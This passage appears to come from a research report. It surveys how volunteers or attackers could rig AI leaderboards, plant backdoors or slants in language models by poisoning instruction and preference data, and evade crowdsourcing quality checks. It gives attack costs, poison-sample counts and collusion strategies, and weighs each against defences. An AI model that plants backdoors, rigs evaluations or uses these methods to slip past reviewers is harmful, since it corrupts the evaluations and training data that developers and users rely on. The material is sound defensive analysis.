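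Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, used records of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attack on a leaderboard. An attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers about 95% of the time. The attacker voted for that model whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise didn't vote. Raising a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to send about 206,000 requests to cast them because the site picks models largely at random.

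Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, though one climb took 1,236. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes to begin with, which is much the same reason small languages are vulnerable. Raising one model from 129th to 125th place took 381 votes.

Huang and colleagues also estimated the cost. If the attack needs *N* actions and the site allows each account at most *m*, then

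cost = ⌈*N* ÷ *m*⌉ × price of an account + *N* × price of an action + cost of learning to recognise the model,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Without any defences one account is enough, and the total is about $440, nearly all of it for recognising the model. If the site allowed 100 requests per account, the climb from fifth place to first would need 2,060 accounts. The site could also refuse repeated prompts, which would add about $2.20 per action, or some $450,000 for the same climb. Neither measure would stop an attacker rich enough to hire real people, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

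Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient attack using a similar set of past votes, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The models' scores depend on each other, so an attacker can also help a favoured model by voting on matchups between two others, for example to lower the score of a model ranked just above it. The table gives the results for models that started at around 92nd place, assuming the attacker always knew which models had answered.

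| Dishonest votes or abstentions | Places gained by rigging only the favoured model's contests | Places gained by rigging every contest |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

The 20,000 votes were little more than 1% of the total. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 honest votes from other users, the favoured model lost only about one of the places it had gained. They report that some models can rise with only hundreds of rigged votes.

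Neither team tried its attack on the live Chatbot Arena site. Huang and colleagues told the platform about the problem in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. Min and colleagues contacted it that September. The platform already had bot detection, limits on voting speed and a check for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. In a note that Huang and colleagues published, it said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking, which is reassuring mainly about crude attacks.

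Defences reduced the effect of rigged votes in the simulations but didn't eliminate it. Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted what the existing scores predicted. At the strictest setting they tried, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model six or seven places instead of about ten. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes open ranking code and the release of some voting data, which let outsiders check the site's calculations. It doesn't describe how the site filters out dishonest votes.

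### Later studies of vote rigging

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a group's share of the votes matters more than the number of votes it casts. The researchers worked with about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. With up to 10,000 strategic votes, they raised some models by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. The number of strategic votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, and 2% of 5 million is 100,000.

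A group with a 2% share would have achieved much less against OpenAssistant's reviewers, who would have accepted about one insult in 850. A message needs two acceptances out of three, so the honest majority usually outvotes a lone member of the group. On a leaderboard, every vote counts toward the total. OpenAssistant's close rankings are more like a leaderboard, because a small group always has some effect on them.

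New models' rankings are easier to manipulate than the site's total number of votes suggests. Arena lists a model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes, and 100 dishonest votes would be a tenth of that minimum. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal) found that rankings can become unreliable when 10% of votes are poor, whether the voters are malicious or careless.

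A handful of votes can decide a very close contest. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the most influential votes in a set of 57,477. Reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine changed which model came first. In a smaller set of 3,355 votes, they had to reverse 46, and adding votes, up to 5% of the total, did not change the leader. These are best cases for an attacker, who would need to know all the votes and would have to tamper with the site's records to reverse or remove any. When the researchers picked votes at random, the overall order barely changed. Overturning a lead beyond the margin of statistical uncertainty took 13 times as many changes on average.

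*InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) made the attack easier by improving the recognition of unnamed models. In its simulations, an attacker who also voted against rivals needed about 70% fewer requests than one who only voted for the favoured model. Leaderboards for AI-made images have the same weakness. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports that working out which model made an image costs about $5.40, with roughly 85% accuracy. Logins and limits on voting make manipulation harder but don't fully prevent it.

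A group attacking a volunteer dataset would avoid this expense, since its members know which messages they wrote. It may not need to vote dishonestly either. Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 15 places just by adding more contests in a language the favoured model handled well, and as few as 500 could affect the ranking. Each added vote was a genuine preference from the original data. Volunteers could similarly slant a dataset like OpenAssistant by submitting only questions whose honest answers favour their side. The released data would be slanted even if every reviewer judged every message correctly.

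## How much could planted conversations and dishonest rankings change a trained model?

In laboratory experiments, researchers have planted backdoors in language models with as few as 50 to 90 written examples, which one volunteer could produce in a few days. It took far more dishonest rankings to change an assistant, and making a model worse at everything would take an even larger share of the data. In almost all of these experiments, though, the researchers put the poisoned data straight into the training set, so they didn't test whether it would get past reviewers. OpenAssistant's reviewers would probably have rejected many of the examples.

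### The first experiments with planted examples

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tried to make models give a favourable label to any text that mentioned a chosen phrase. They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on ten sets of about 500 short texts. Half of the sets were for classifying texts as positive or negative, and the other half were for classifying them as abusive or not. The researchers added favourably labelled texts that mentioned the phrase to five of the ten sets. They then tested the models on unfavourable texts that mentioned the phrase, from 13 tasks not used in training.

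With 100 planted examples, about 2% of the data, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of these texts. These examples had false labels, so a reviewer could have noticed an insult marked as praise. With correct labels, 100 examples still caused errors on 55.6% of the texts, and 400 caused errors on 77.6%. In the false-label experiments, accuracy on texts without the phrase did not change, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

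The result with correct labels is more worrying for volunteer projects, because a reviewer who checks each example finds no error. It resembles a partisan submitting only true facts that favour one side. But Wan and colleagues chose their examples using a second language model, which few trolls would bother to do, and the models they poisoned only had to pick a label. An assistant that writes whole paragraphs may be harder to slant.

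In a second experiment, the researchers made models give garbled answers, often a single character, to any request that contained the phrase. The variety of tasks in the planted examples mattered more than the number of examples. When 756 planted examples covered only two kinds of task, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost. When the same number covered 36 kinds of task, scores fell by at least 42.9 points. A group could easily have varied its examples in OpenAssistant or Dolly, where contributors could write about almost anything, but reviewers would have quickly rejected one-character answers.

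### Does a larger dataset dilute the poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data. One hundred examples were 2% of Wan and colleagues' data and would be only about 0.1% of OpenAssistant's finished conversations, but that smaller share may not make OpenAssistant much safer.

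In their largest experiment, they trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, through the first stage of training, in which a model learns from web text. Planting 250 documents made models of every size write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Planting 100 did not work. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This figure doesn't carry over directly to volunteer conversations, which developers use later, in instruction tuning.

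Fewer examples were enough in instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German when the questions contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 planted examples made it do so more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. A formula fitted to these results gives the success rate for *k* planted examples in a dataset of *n*:

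success = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*).

To reach 80%, *k* has to be about 30 in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 34 in one of 100,000. The attacker therefore needs only three or four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold for datasets of a very different size.

Nobody reviewed what the attackers in these experiments wrote, whereas most volunteers' work is reviewed. OpenAssistant's volunteers often rejected messages in the wrong language, and a German answer to an English question is clearly in the wrong language. They would probably also have red-flagged a helpful answer to a harmful request. In the Llama experiment, the researchers also matched every planted answer with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. These refusals may have helped to tie the bad behaviour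 to the trigger, and a group of malicious volunteers would have had to write them too or hope that honest volunteers did.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which the share of poisoned examples seemed to matter, rather than their number. The researchers trained a model to describe one subject more favourably whenever a request mentioned another. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. However, the attack might still depend on a fixed number of poisoned examples, because 2,000 may already have been more than enough. Poisoned examples also made up 40% of the data in both cases, and no group could have supplied that share of OpenAssistant's data without being noticed.

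Larger models may be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of poisoned data. Wan and colleagues found the same when they changed how models labelled texts. In their experiment with garbled answers, however, the largest model lost 25.0 points and the smallest lost 36.9, so the effect of size may depend on the attacker's goal.

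### When clean examples strengthen the poison

Other people's honest contributions can even make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer everything in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a particular name. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German.

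The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for requests without the name. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never when it didn't. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, did so 98.7% of the time after similar training.

Clarke and colleagues suggest the following explanation. In the poisoned data, the name and the task of writing number lists always occur together, and training ties the German mostly to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the effect stays hidden. The clean lists involve the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only thing that can account for it. In their simplified model, the strength of the planted behaviour is

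*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)),

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples and *N* the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that closely matches the poison. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to change, and the researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 250 poisoned examples, even the matching data raises it no higher than about 14%.

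Reviewers would find this kind of attack very hard to stop, since they would see only correct lists of numbers. But the lists work only if the developer starts from the same model that generated them, and volunteers could not have known which models developers would later choose.

Another experiment avoids this difficulty. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 answers that used outdated bird names, which anyone could copy from an old book. With this data alone, the model wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in only 8.1% of its answers to general questions. When they added 20,000 answers with current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% for questions that contained the trigger.

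The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the current bird names with records from Dolly. Few honest volunteers would happen to write thousands of requests as narrow as the ones about bird names, so the group would have to write most of the matching clean examples itself. A weaker version of the effect did appear with general data. Under a prompt that asked only for a passing grade, a model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time after training on poisoned examples alone, and 9.7% of the time when general instructions made up most of the data.

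Clarke and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Keshavs that is closer to what a partisan might want. Keshavs planted a political bias in Qwen3.5-9B by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of 20,000 examples (100 to 4,000). The effect did not grow in proportion to the share of poisoned examples. However, the trigger was the opening of the model's own answer, so users could not have activated the bias just by asking about politics.

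### How many people could write the examples?

The table compares 100 and 250 examples with the size of each dataset. The last column divides 250 by the average number of released contributions per person, based on published contributor counts.

| Dataset | Size | 100 examples equal | 250 examples equal | Average contributors needed to write 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, finished conversations in the first release | About 92,000 messages | 0.11% | 0.27% | 22 |
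| Dolly | About 15,000 records | 0.67% | 1.7% | 83 |
| Aya, average language | About 3,140 pairs | 3.2% | 8.0% | 4 |
| Aya, Kurdish | 79 pairs | 127% | 316% | 4 |

The shares for OpenAssistant are slightly too low, because models learn mainly from answers, which make up only about two thirds of the messages in a finished tree. The figure of 83 for Dolly assumes that 5,000 employees took part, which is probably too many.

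One motivated person could have written 250 answers in any of the projects. At ten minutes per answer, that takes about 42 hours, or one working week. At three minutes each, which is realistic for Aya's short answers, it takes about 12 hours. At least one Aya contributor submitted many times more than 250 answers, and two employees could have shared the work in Dolly's one-week contest.

Getting false answers past review is therefore much harder than writing them. By the previous section's estimates, a saboteur would have to submit about 1,800 obvious lies to OpenAssistant to get 50 released, but only 56 disguised falsehoods. But a backdoor usually depends on answers that look strange next to the request, which makes them harder to disguise. Dolly and Aya document no rule for excluding bad entries, so even strange answers could have been released in those datasets.

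### Why a flipped ranking pushes scores the wrong way

Of the three datasets, only OpenAssistant could pass dishonest rankings on to a reward model, because Dolly contains no rankings and Aya's published files contain no ratings.

Training a reward model lowers −log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)) for each pair in which people preferred reply *w* to reply *l*. If *m* is the score of the good answer about tap water minus the score of the bad one, an honest pair raises *m* in proportion to 1 − σ(*m*), and a flipped pair lowers it in proportion to σ(*m*). When the good answer is already two points ahead, these values are 0.12 and 0.88, so one dishonest ranking moves the scores about seven times as far as one more honest ranking would.

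This imbalance shrinks as the lies take effect. Suppose that many people compare the same two answers and that a share *f* of the pairs is flipped. The scores stop moving when the two forces balance:

(1 − *f*)(1 − σ(*m*)) = *f*σ(*m*), which gives *m* = log((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*).

If 10% of the pairs are flipped, the reward model scores the good answer 2.2 points above the other. The gap falls to 0.85 points at 30% and to zero at 50%. Flips scattered evenly over a dataset narrow the gap, but they don't reverse the ranking until they outnumber the honest pairs.

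Honest people never use the trigger, so every pair that contains it may be flipped, even if these pairs are only 1% of the dataset. A model that recognises the trigger can then learn the opposite judgment for those requests alone. Rare topics are similarly vulnerable. If OpenAssistant held only 20 ranked pairs about chlorine, a group that flipped 11 of them could reverse the preference on that subject. The group might need to flip a few more, because reward models also generalise from other subjects.

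### From the reward model to the assistant

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters obey any harmful request containing a trigger. They used about 42,500 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful answer in each pair. For some pairs, they added the trigger to the request and swapped the answers, so that the more harmful one was marked as preferred.

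The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows how often the smaller one gave the safer answer a higher score.

| Flipped pairs | Number | Correct without the trigger | Correct with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | About 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The assistants that Rando and Tramèr trained with these reward models were much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only once about 5% of the pairs were flipped. For a backdoor limited to one harmful subject, flipping 3% of the pairs, or about 1,280, was enough. They suspect that this kind of training resists small amounts of poisoned data because it already has to work despite disagreements among honest people.

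Their attacker also had more power than an OpenAssistant volunteer. The attacker both wrote the request and ranked the answers, nobody checked the ranking, and the developer reused those requests when training the assistant. OpenAssistant merged three people's rankings, so two honest rankers could have outvoted the attacker.

Such an attack on OpenAssistant would have taken one person with two accounts roughly 27 hours at half a minute per ranking, but only if the person could choose what to rank. A finished nine-message tree contains three pairs of competing answers, so the first release had around 33,000 pairs. Five percent of these is about 1,650, and each needs two dishonest rankings, or 3,300 in total. Unlike Rando and Tramèr's attacker, OpenAssistant's volunteers also wrote the answers they ranked, so a group could have supplied a harmful answer itself instead of waiting for a model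 to produce one, though reviewers would have had to accept it first.

RankPoison, a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues, changed the style of a model's answers just by flipping the rankings of existing pairs in the preference data. In PoisonBench, a set of tests that Fu and colleagues published in 2024, the attacker also controlled the requests and the answers. PoisonBench showed that backdoors also work when developers train the assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

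### Injecting claims through users' votes

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) had less power than a volunteer. Like any user, the attacker could only send requests to a chatbot and give its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The attacker worded requests so that the chatbot sometimes produced a false claim, then voted for the claim. This created misleading training data without the attacker writing any of the answers. The researchers mostly used Zephyr 7B, an open model, with 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned.

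The effect depended on what they planted and how they tested it.

| Planted behaviour | Before the attack | After 200 poisoned votes | In free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal, multiple choice | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the request | Little change |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% | Little change |
| Insecure computer code, multiple choice | Not given | 53% | 60% of answers |

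Free-form questions are the better test, because people rarely offer an assistant two answers to choose from. For the false claims, the model reverted to its earlier answers even with 2,000 poisoned votes. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes among 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already write such code and only had to do so more often, whereas the false claims contradicted its earlier training.

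Volunteers could do more than this attacker, because they can write the answers. To find the upper limit, Hillel and colleagues put 200 false answers about invented subjects directly into the data and marked them as good. The model then repeated the false claims in 93% of its free-form answers. A group that wrote false answers for OpenAssistant and got them ranked first would have been closer to this position than to a chatbot user's. However, the model had no prior information about the invented subjects, and it probably has some about safe chlorine levels, so the rate might be lower for false claims about chlorine.

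As in the experiments with written examples, the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time in multiple-choice tests. A model trained with a second method also made the false claims about the invented animals, but only in 5% of free-form answers.

### Poisoned rankings that train another judge

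Developers now often train a small model on human rankings and use it to judge many more answers, so a dishonest ranking could affect comparisons that no volunteer saw. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested this by using a 0.5-billion-parameter judge's rankings to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model about 14 times its size. They poisoned 5% to 20% of the judge's training pairs by marking harmful answers as better. They measured how often a separate reward model preferred Qwen2.5-7B's answers after this training to its answers before.

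On requests meant to test harmlessness, the score fell from 70.1% at 5% poisoning to 62.2% at 20%. When training gave less weight to comparisons the judge was unsure about, it fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. These results start at 5%, so they don't show how much damage the first 5% did. The smaller drop could also be partly due to chance, since scores in the paper's main experiments often varied by two to four points between different parts of the test data.

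The attacker used a reward model to pick the most damaging pairs and could flip them without being outvoted. An OpenAssistant volunteer could have run a reward model at home but could not have controlled the merged ranking alone.

In the same paper, an uneven mix of honest rankings shifted a model about as much as raising the poison from 5% to 20% did. When Afzali and colleagues trained the judge on 20% harmlessness pairs and 80% helpfulness pairs instead of equal amounts, the larger model's harmlessness score fell by 4.4 or 4.9 points, depending on the method. Volunteers who preferred to rank one type of answer could therefore have caused a similar shift without any dishonesty.

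### Backdoor, slant and general decline

A backdoor needs the least poisoned data, because honest data contains almost nothing that contradicts it. A slant on one topic can need nearly as little if the topic is rare or a name serves as the trigger. A general decline needs the most, because honest examples on every subject counteract the poisoned ones.

| Outcome | Evidence | Main difficulty for volunteers |
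|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 50 to 90 written examples in datasets of up to 100,000 (Souly and colleagues), or about 2,130 flipped pairs (Rando and Tramèr) | Getting strange answers past reviewers, or outvoting other rankers |
| Slant on one topic | 100 correctly labelled texts in about 5,000 (Wan and colleagues) | Changing free-form answers, not just labels |
| General decline | Harmlessness score 4 to 8 points lower after poisoning rose from 5% to 20% (Afzali and colleagues) | Producing enough material |

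A backdoor can be hard to tell apart from a slant when its trigger is something ordinary users type, such as the name of a politician or a product. Wan and colleagues' experiment used triggers of this kind. A company that wanted to promote its water filters would have little use for a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to type or trick someone else into typing.

The evidence on general decline is indirect, because few of these researchers tried to cause it. When Rando and Tramèr flipped 10% of their pairs, the reward model stayed as accurate as before on requests without the trigger. Afzali and colleagues used a small judge that agreed with people on only about 63% of the pairs in one dataset, yet a 14-billion-parameter model trained on its rankings scored 80.6%, slightly better than the 78.8% scored by a model trained on people's rankings.

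However, these differences were not sabotage, and training gave less weight to the comparisons the judge found difficult. A saboteur would concentrate on clear cases. The example still suggests that someone who ranked answers at random in OpenAssistant would have wasted most of their effort.

### Mixing with other data and later training

Developers rarely train on one volunteer dataset alone. The results from Souly and colleagues suggest that mixing in other datasets will do little to weaken a backdoor, but training on clean data after the volunteer data may help a great deal. When they trained Llama on the poisoned examples first, the backdoor's success rate fell close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Poisoned examples at the end of training remained effective if there were at least 100 of them and the size of each training step stayed constant.

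Training settings matter too. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 planted examples when each one changed the model strongly, and about 90 when each changed it only slightly. Wan and colleagues found that their models learned ordinary tasks faster than the planted behaviour. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the error rate on texts with the phrase from 92.8% to 21.4%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%, a loss that a developer who doesn't know about the poison has little reason to accept.

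Safety training can remove a backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger. Souly and colleagues started with versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on 10,000 examples, of which 90 or 180 had been planted to make the model switch to German in response to a trigger. They then trained these models further on German questions with English answers, none of which needed to contain the trigger. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. Similar training with 2,000 examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia 6.9B, an open research model.

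This training had an advantage because it directly opposed the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues also point to earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors in Anthropic's models survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Developers routinely train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that unlocks such requests faces some opposition. They don't routinely train assistants on facts such as the safe level of chlorine in tap water. If a false figure survives instruction tuning, later training will probably correct it only by chance, for example if another dataset includes the right one.

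## Can statistical checks find dishonest volunteers?

Statistical checks can find volunteers who rate carelessly or sabotage a project alone, because their ratings don't match anyone else's. The checks are much weaker against a coordinated group, because its members' ratings match each other. They may even score those members as the most reliable people on the project. Organisers can counter this by rating some messages themselves, but a 2016 mathematical guarantee for this method also requires far more ratings from each volunteer than OpenAssistant collected.

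### Weighting votes by reliability

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight, so someone who ticks boxes at random counts as much as someone who looks up the facts. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability together. Many crowdsourcing projects have adopted it, according to *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018).

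When organisers don't know the correct labels, they can't count each rater's mistakes directly. The Dawid–Skene method estimates both the labels and each rater's reliability. It starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how reliable each rater is. It then uses those reliabilities to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

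In a simplified version, raters accept or reject answers, and *a* is the share of verdicts a rater gets right. Each vote then has the weight

weight = log(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)),

and the verdict with the larger total wins. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero. The full method keeps separate figures for good and bad answers, so that it can recognise a rater who accepts everything. It also treats each label as a probability until the end.

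Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 20 answers honestly, and each gets two wrong, never the same ones. Dan and Eve guess independently, and each gets ten wrong. On one answer, both guessers happen to make the same mistake as Ana, so the majority vote is wrong by three to two, but it is right on the other 19.

| Rater | Agrees with the majority vote | Weight | Agrees with the corrected labels | Weight |
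|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 19 of 20 | 2.94 | 18 of 20 | 2.20 |
| Ben and Cleo | 17 of 20 each | 1.73 each | 18 of 20 each | 2.20 each |
| Dan and Eve | 11 of 20 each | 0.20 each | 10 of 20 each | 0 |

After the first round, Ben and Cleo have a combined weight of 3.47 on the disputed answer, against 3.35 for the other three. This changes the label to the correct one, and in the next round the guessers lose all their influence. Someone who is wrong more than half the time gets a negative weight, so a lone saboteur who always votes for the wrong answer would help the organisers.

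### Colluders who look reliable

Now suppose that Dan and Eve collude. They give the same verdict on all 20 answers and are wrong on ten. The honest raters find this batch harder. Each gets four answers wrong, and again no two of them miss the same one. Two of each honest rater's mistakes fall on answers that the colluders also get wrong, so the majority vote is wrong on six answers.

| Rater | Agrees with the majority vote | Weight | Agrees with the new labels | Weight |
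|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and Eve | 16 of 20 each | 1.39 each | 20 of 20 each | Unlimited |
| Ana, Ben and Cleo | 14 of 20 each | 0.85 each | 10 of 20 each | 0 |

The two colluders now have a combined weight of 2.77 and the three honest raters have 2.54, so the colluders can outvote all three honest raters. In the next round, the method scores the colluders as perfect and the honest raters as guessers. Ten of the 20 labels are wrong, compared with six under a simple majority vote.

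This happens because the method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Two independent raters who agreed on 20 verdicts in a row would very probably both be right.

Honest raters give some protection if they are accurate. If Ana, Ben and Cleo had been right 90% of the time, as in the first example, the method would have started from a better majority vote and given the colluders no weight. But people who compare AI answers often disagree. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of 227 annotators who could choose either of two answers or a tie. The average was 0.646, where 1 means always right.

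A cleverer group would not give the same verdict every time. Miao and colleagues designed an attack in which dishonest raters agree with honest ones on items whose labels they couldn't change anyway. This makes them look reliable, and they use the extra weight to overturn close decisions. The attacker chooses votes that maximise

number of labels changed + λ × total estimated reliability of the dishonest raters,

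where λ sets how much the attacker values a good disguise. Miao and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see every honest vote. OpenAssistant's reviewers probably couldn't, but they could easily have guessed that everyone would accept a clear answer about the capital of France.

The organisers could also look for collusion directly by counting how often accounts review each other. Suppose a project has 500 equally active reviewers and assigns messages at random. If an author of 50 messages receives 150 reviews, each of the other reviewers should supply about 0.3 of them on average, so someone who supplied 20 would stand out. In a language with only five active people, each of the other four would supply about 37 of the 150 reviews even without colluding, so the organisers could not use the count to detect collusion.

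### Gold questions and how workers recognise them

A gold question is a question whose correct answer the organisers already know. They mix gold questions in with ordinary ones and remove people who get too many of the gold questions wrong. This compares each person's answers with the organisers', so colluders gain nothing by agreeing with each other.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides. OpenAssistant's volunteers gave an average of about 34 quality ratings each in the first release, so the rule calls for six gold questions per volunteer. Someone guessing between two options would get at least five of the six right 11% of the time.

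Good gold questions are hard to write for conversations because many requests have several equally good answers, and organisers need pairs in which one answer is clearly better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to select preference questions whose answers are highly certain. However, a dishonest rater has the least reason to lie on these questions.

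Workers who cooperate can recognise gold questions without knowing their answers, as Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. They can do this because organisers show the same small set of gold questions to many people, but each ordinary question to only a few. In the attack, a browser add-on turns every question into a short code and sends it to a shared server. The server counts the codes and flags questions that have appeared unusually often for the workers.

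Checco and colleagues modelled a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones. Each worker starts with ten gold questions and then sees one gold question on each ten-question page. Three workers answer each ordinary question, and nobody can complete more than nine pages. By the end, each gold question has therefore appeared at least 14 times on average, compared with three times for each ordinary question. The attack also works when software varies the gold questions slightly, because similar questions produce similar codes.

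The researchers tested the idea by replaying the records of two real jobs in which workers had classified political sentences. They assumed that every worker used the add-on and paid attention only to the flagged questions. In both jobs, average accuracy on gold questions stayed above 70%, the platform's cutoff for rejecting workers. In the larger job, with 76,183 judgments, workers saved about half their time and their accuracy fell by 4%.

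If only a tenth of the workers had cooperated, they would have saved almost no time, because they would have taken too long to see enough repeated questions. Real workers who tried the system also behaved better than the simulated ones. They spent longer on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

A group that wants its own messages released can pass every gold question without having to recognise any. Its members know which messages they wrote, so they can lie about only those and rate everything else honestly, including the gold questions. Gold questions can therefore remove people who guess or reject everything, but they provide little protection against people who favour their own group's messages.

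### A guarantee that allows for dishonest majorities

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that organisers can pick out good material even if most raters are dishonest and work together. Their model has *n* raters and *m* messages, and each message has a quality between 0 and 1. A share α of the raters is reliable, meaning that they make independent errors but on average agree with the organisers about which messages are better. The other raters may rate however they like, with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

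The organisers assign each person *k* messages at random and rate *k*₀ random messages themselves. They want the best share β of the messages. The theorem promises, with high probability, a selection whose average quality is at most about ε below that of the true best, provided that

*k* is at least about (1 ÷ (βα³ε⁴)) × (*m* ÷ *n*)

*k*₀ is at least about log(1 ÷ (αβε)) ÷ (βε²).

The method relies on reliable raters forming a large group with similar opinions. Most pairs of raters have rated no messages in common, so an algorithm first estimates which messages each person would have rated highest, by looking for a simple pattern that a few large groups could have produced. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, at most 1 ÷ α separate groups can be as large as theirs. The organisers then use their own ratings to find the group that agrees with them.

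Without trusted ratings, it can be impossible to identify dishonest raters statistically. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, dishonest raters can copy the reliable group's pattern of ratings but apply it to the wrong messages. Both groups then look equally consistent, and only someone who has read some of the messages can tell which is right.

The table shows the requirements for selecting the better half of the messages. OpenAssistant's first release had about 12 messages per volunteer. The theorem leaves out constant multipliers, so the table's figures indicate only a rough scale.

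| Reliable raters | Allowed loss of quality, ε | Ratings per person with one message per rater | Ratings per person with 12 messages per rater | Organisers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 1,700 | 21,000 | 120 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 27,000 | 330,000 | 620 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 120,000 | 150 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 160,000 | 1.9 million | 740 |

The organisers could manage their share of the work, since 620 ratings at two minutes per message would take about 21 hours and the number doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. The volunteers would have far too much to do. Even in the easiest case, each would need to make about 600 times OpenAssistant's average of 34 ratings, and in two of the cases each would have to rate more messages than the dataset contains. With 34 ratings each and 90% of raters reliable, the formula gives an ε of about 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing because quality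 only runs from 0 to 1.

The method might work with fewer ratings than the proof requires. Steinhardt and colleagues think their figure for *k* could probably be lowered. For projects with one message per rater, they suggest the true requirement might grow only with 1 ÷ ε². This would reduce the 160,000 ratings in the last row to about 140, which a keen volunteer could manage. But nobody had proved this when they wrote, and OpenAssistant had 12 times as many messages per rater.

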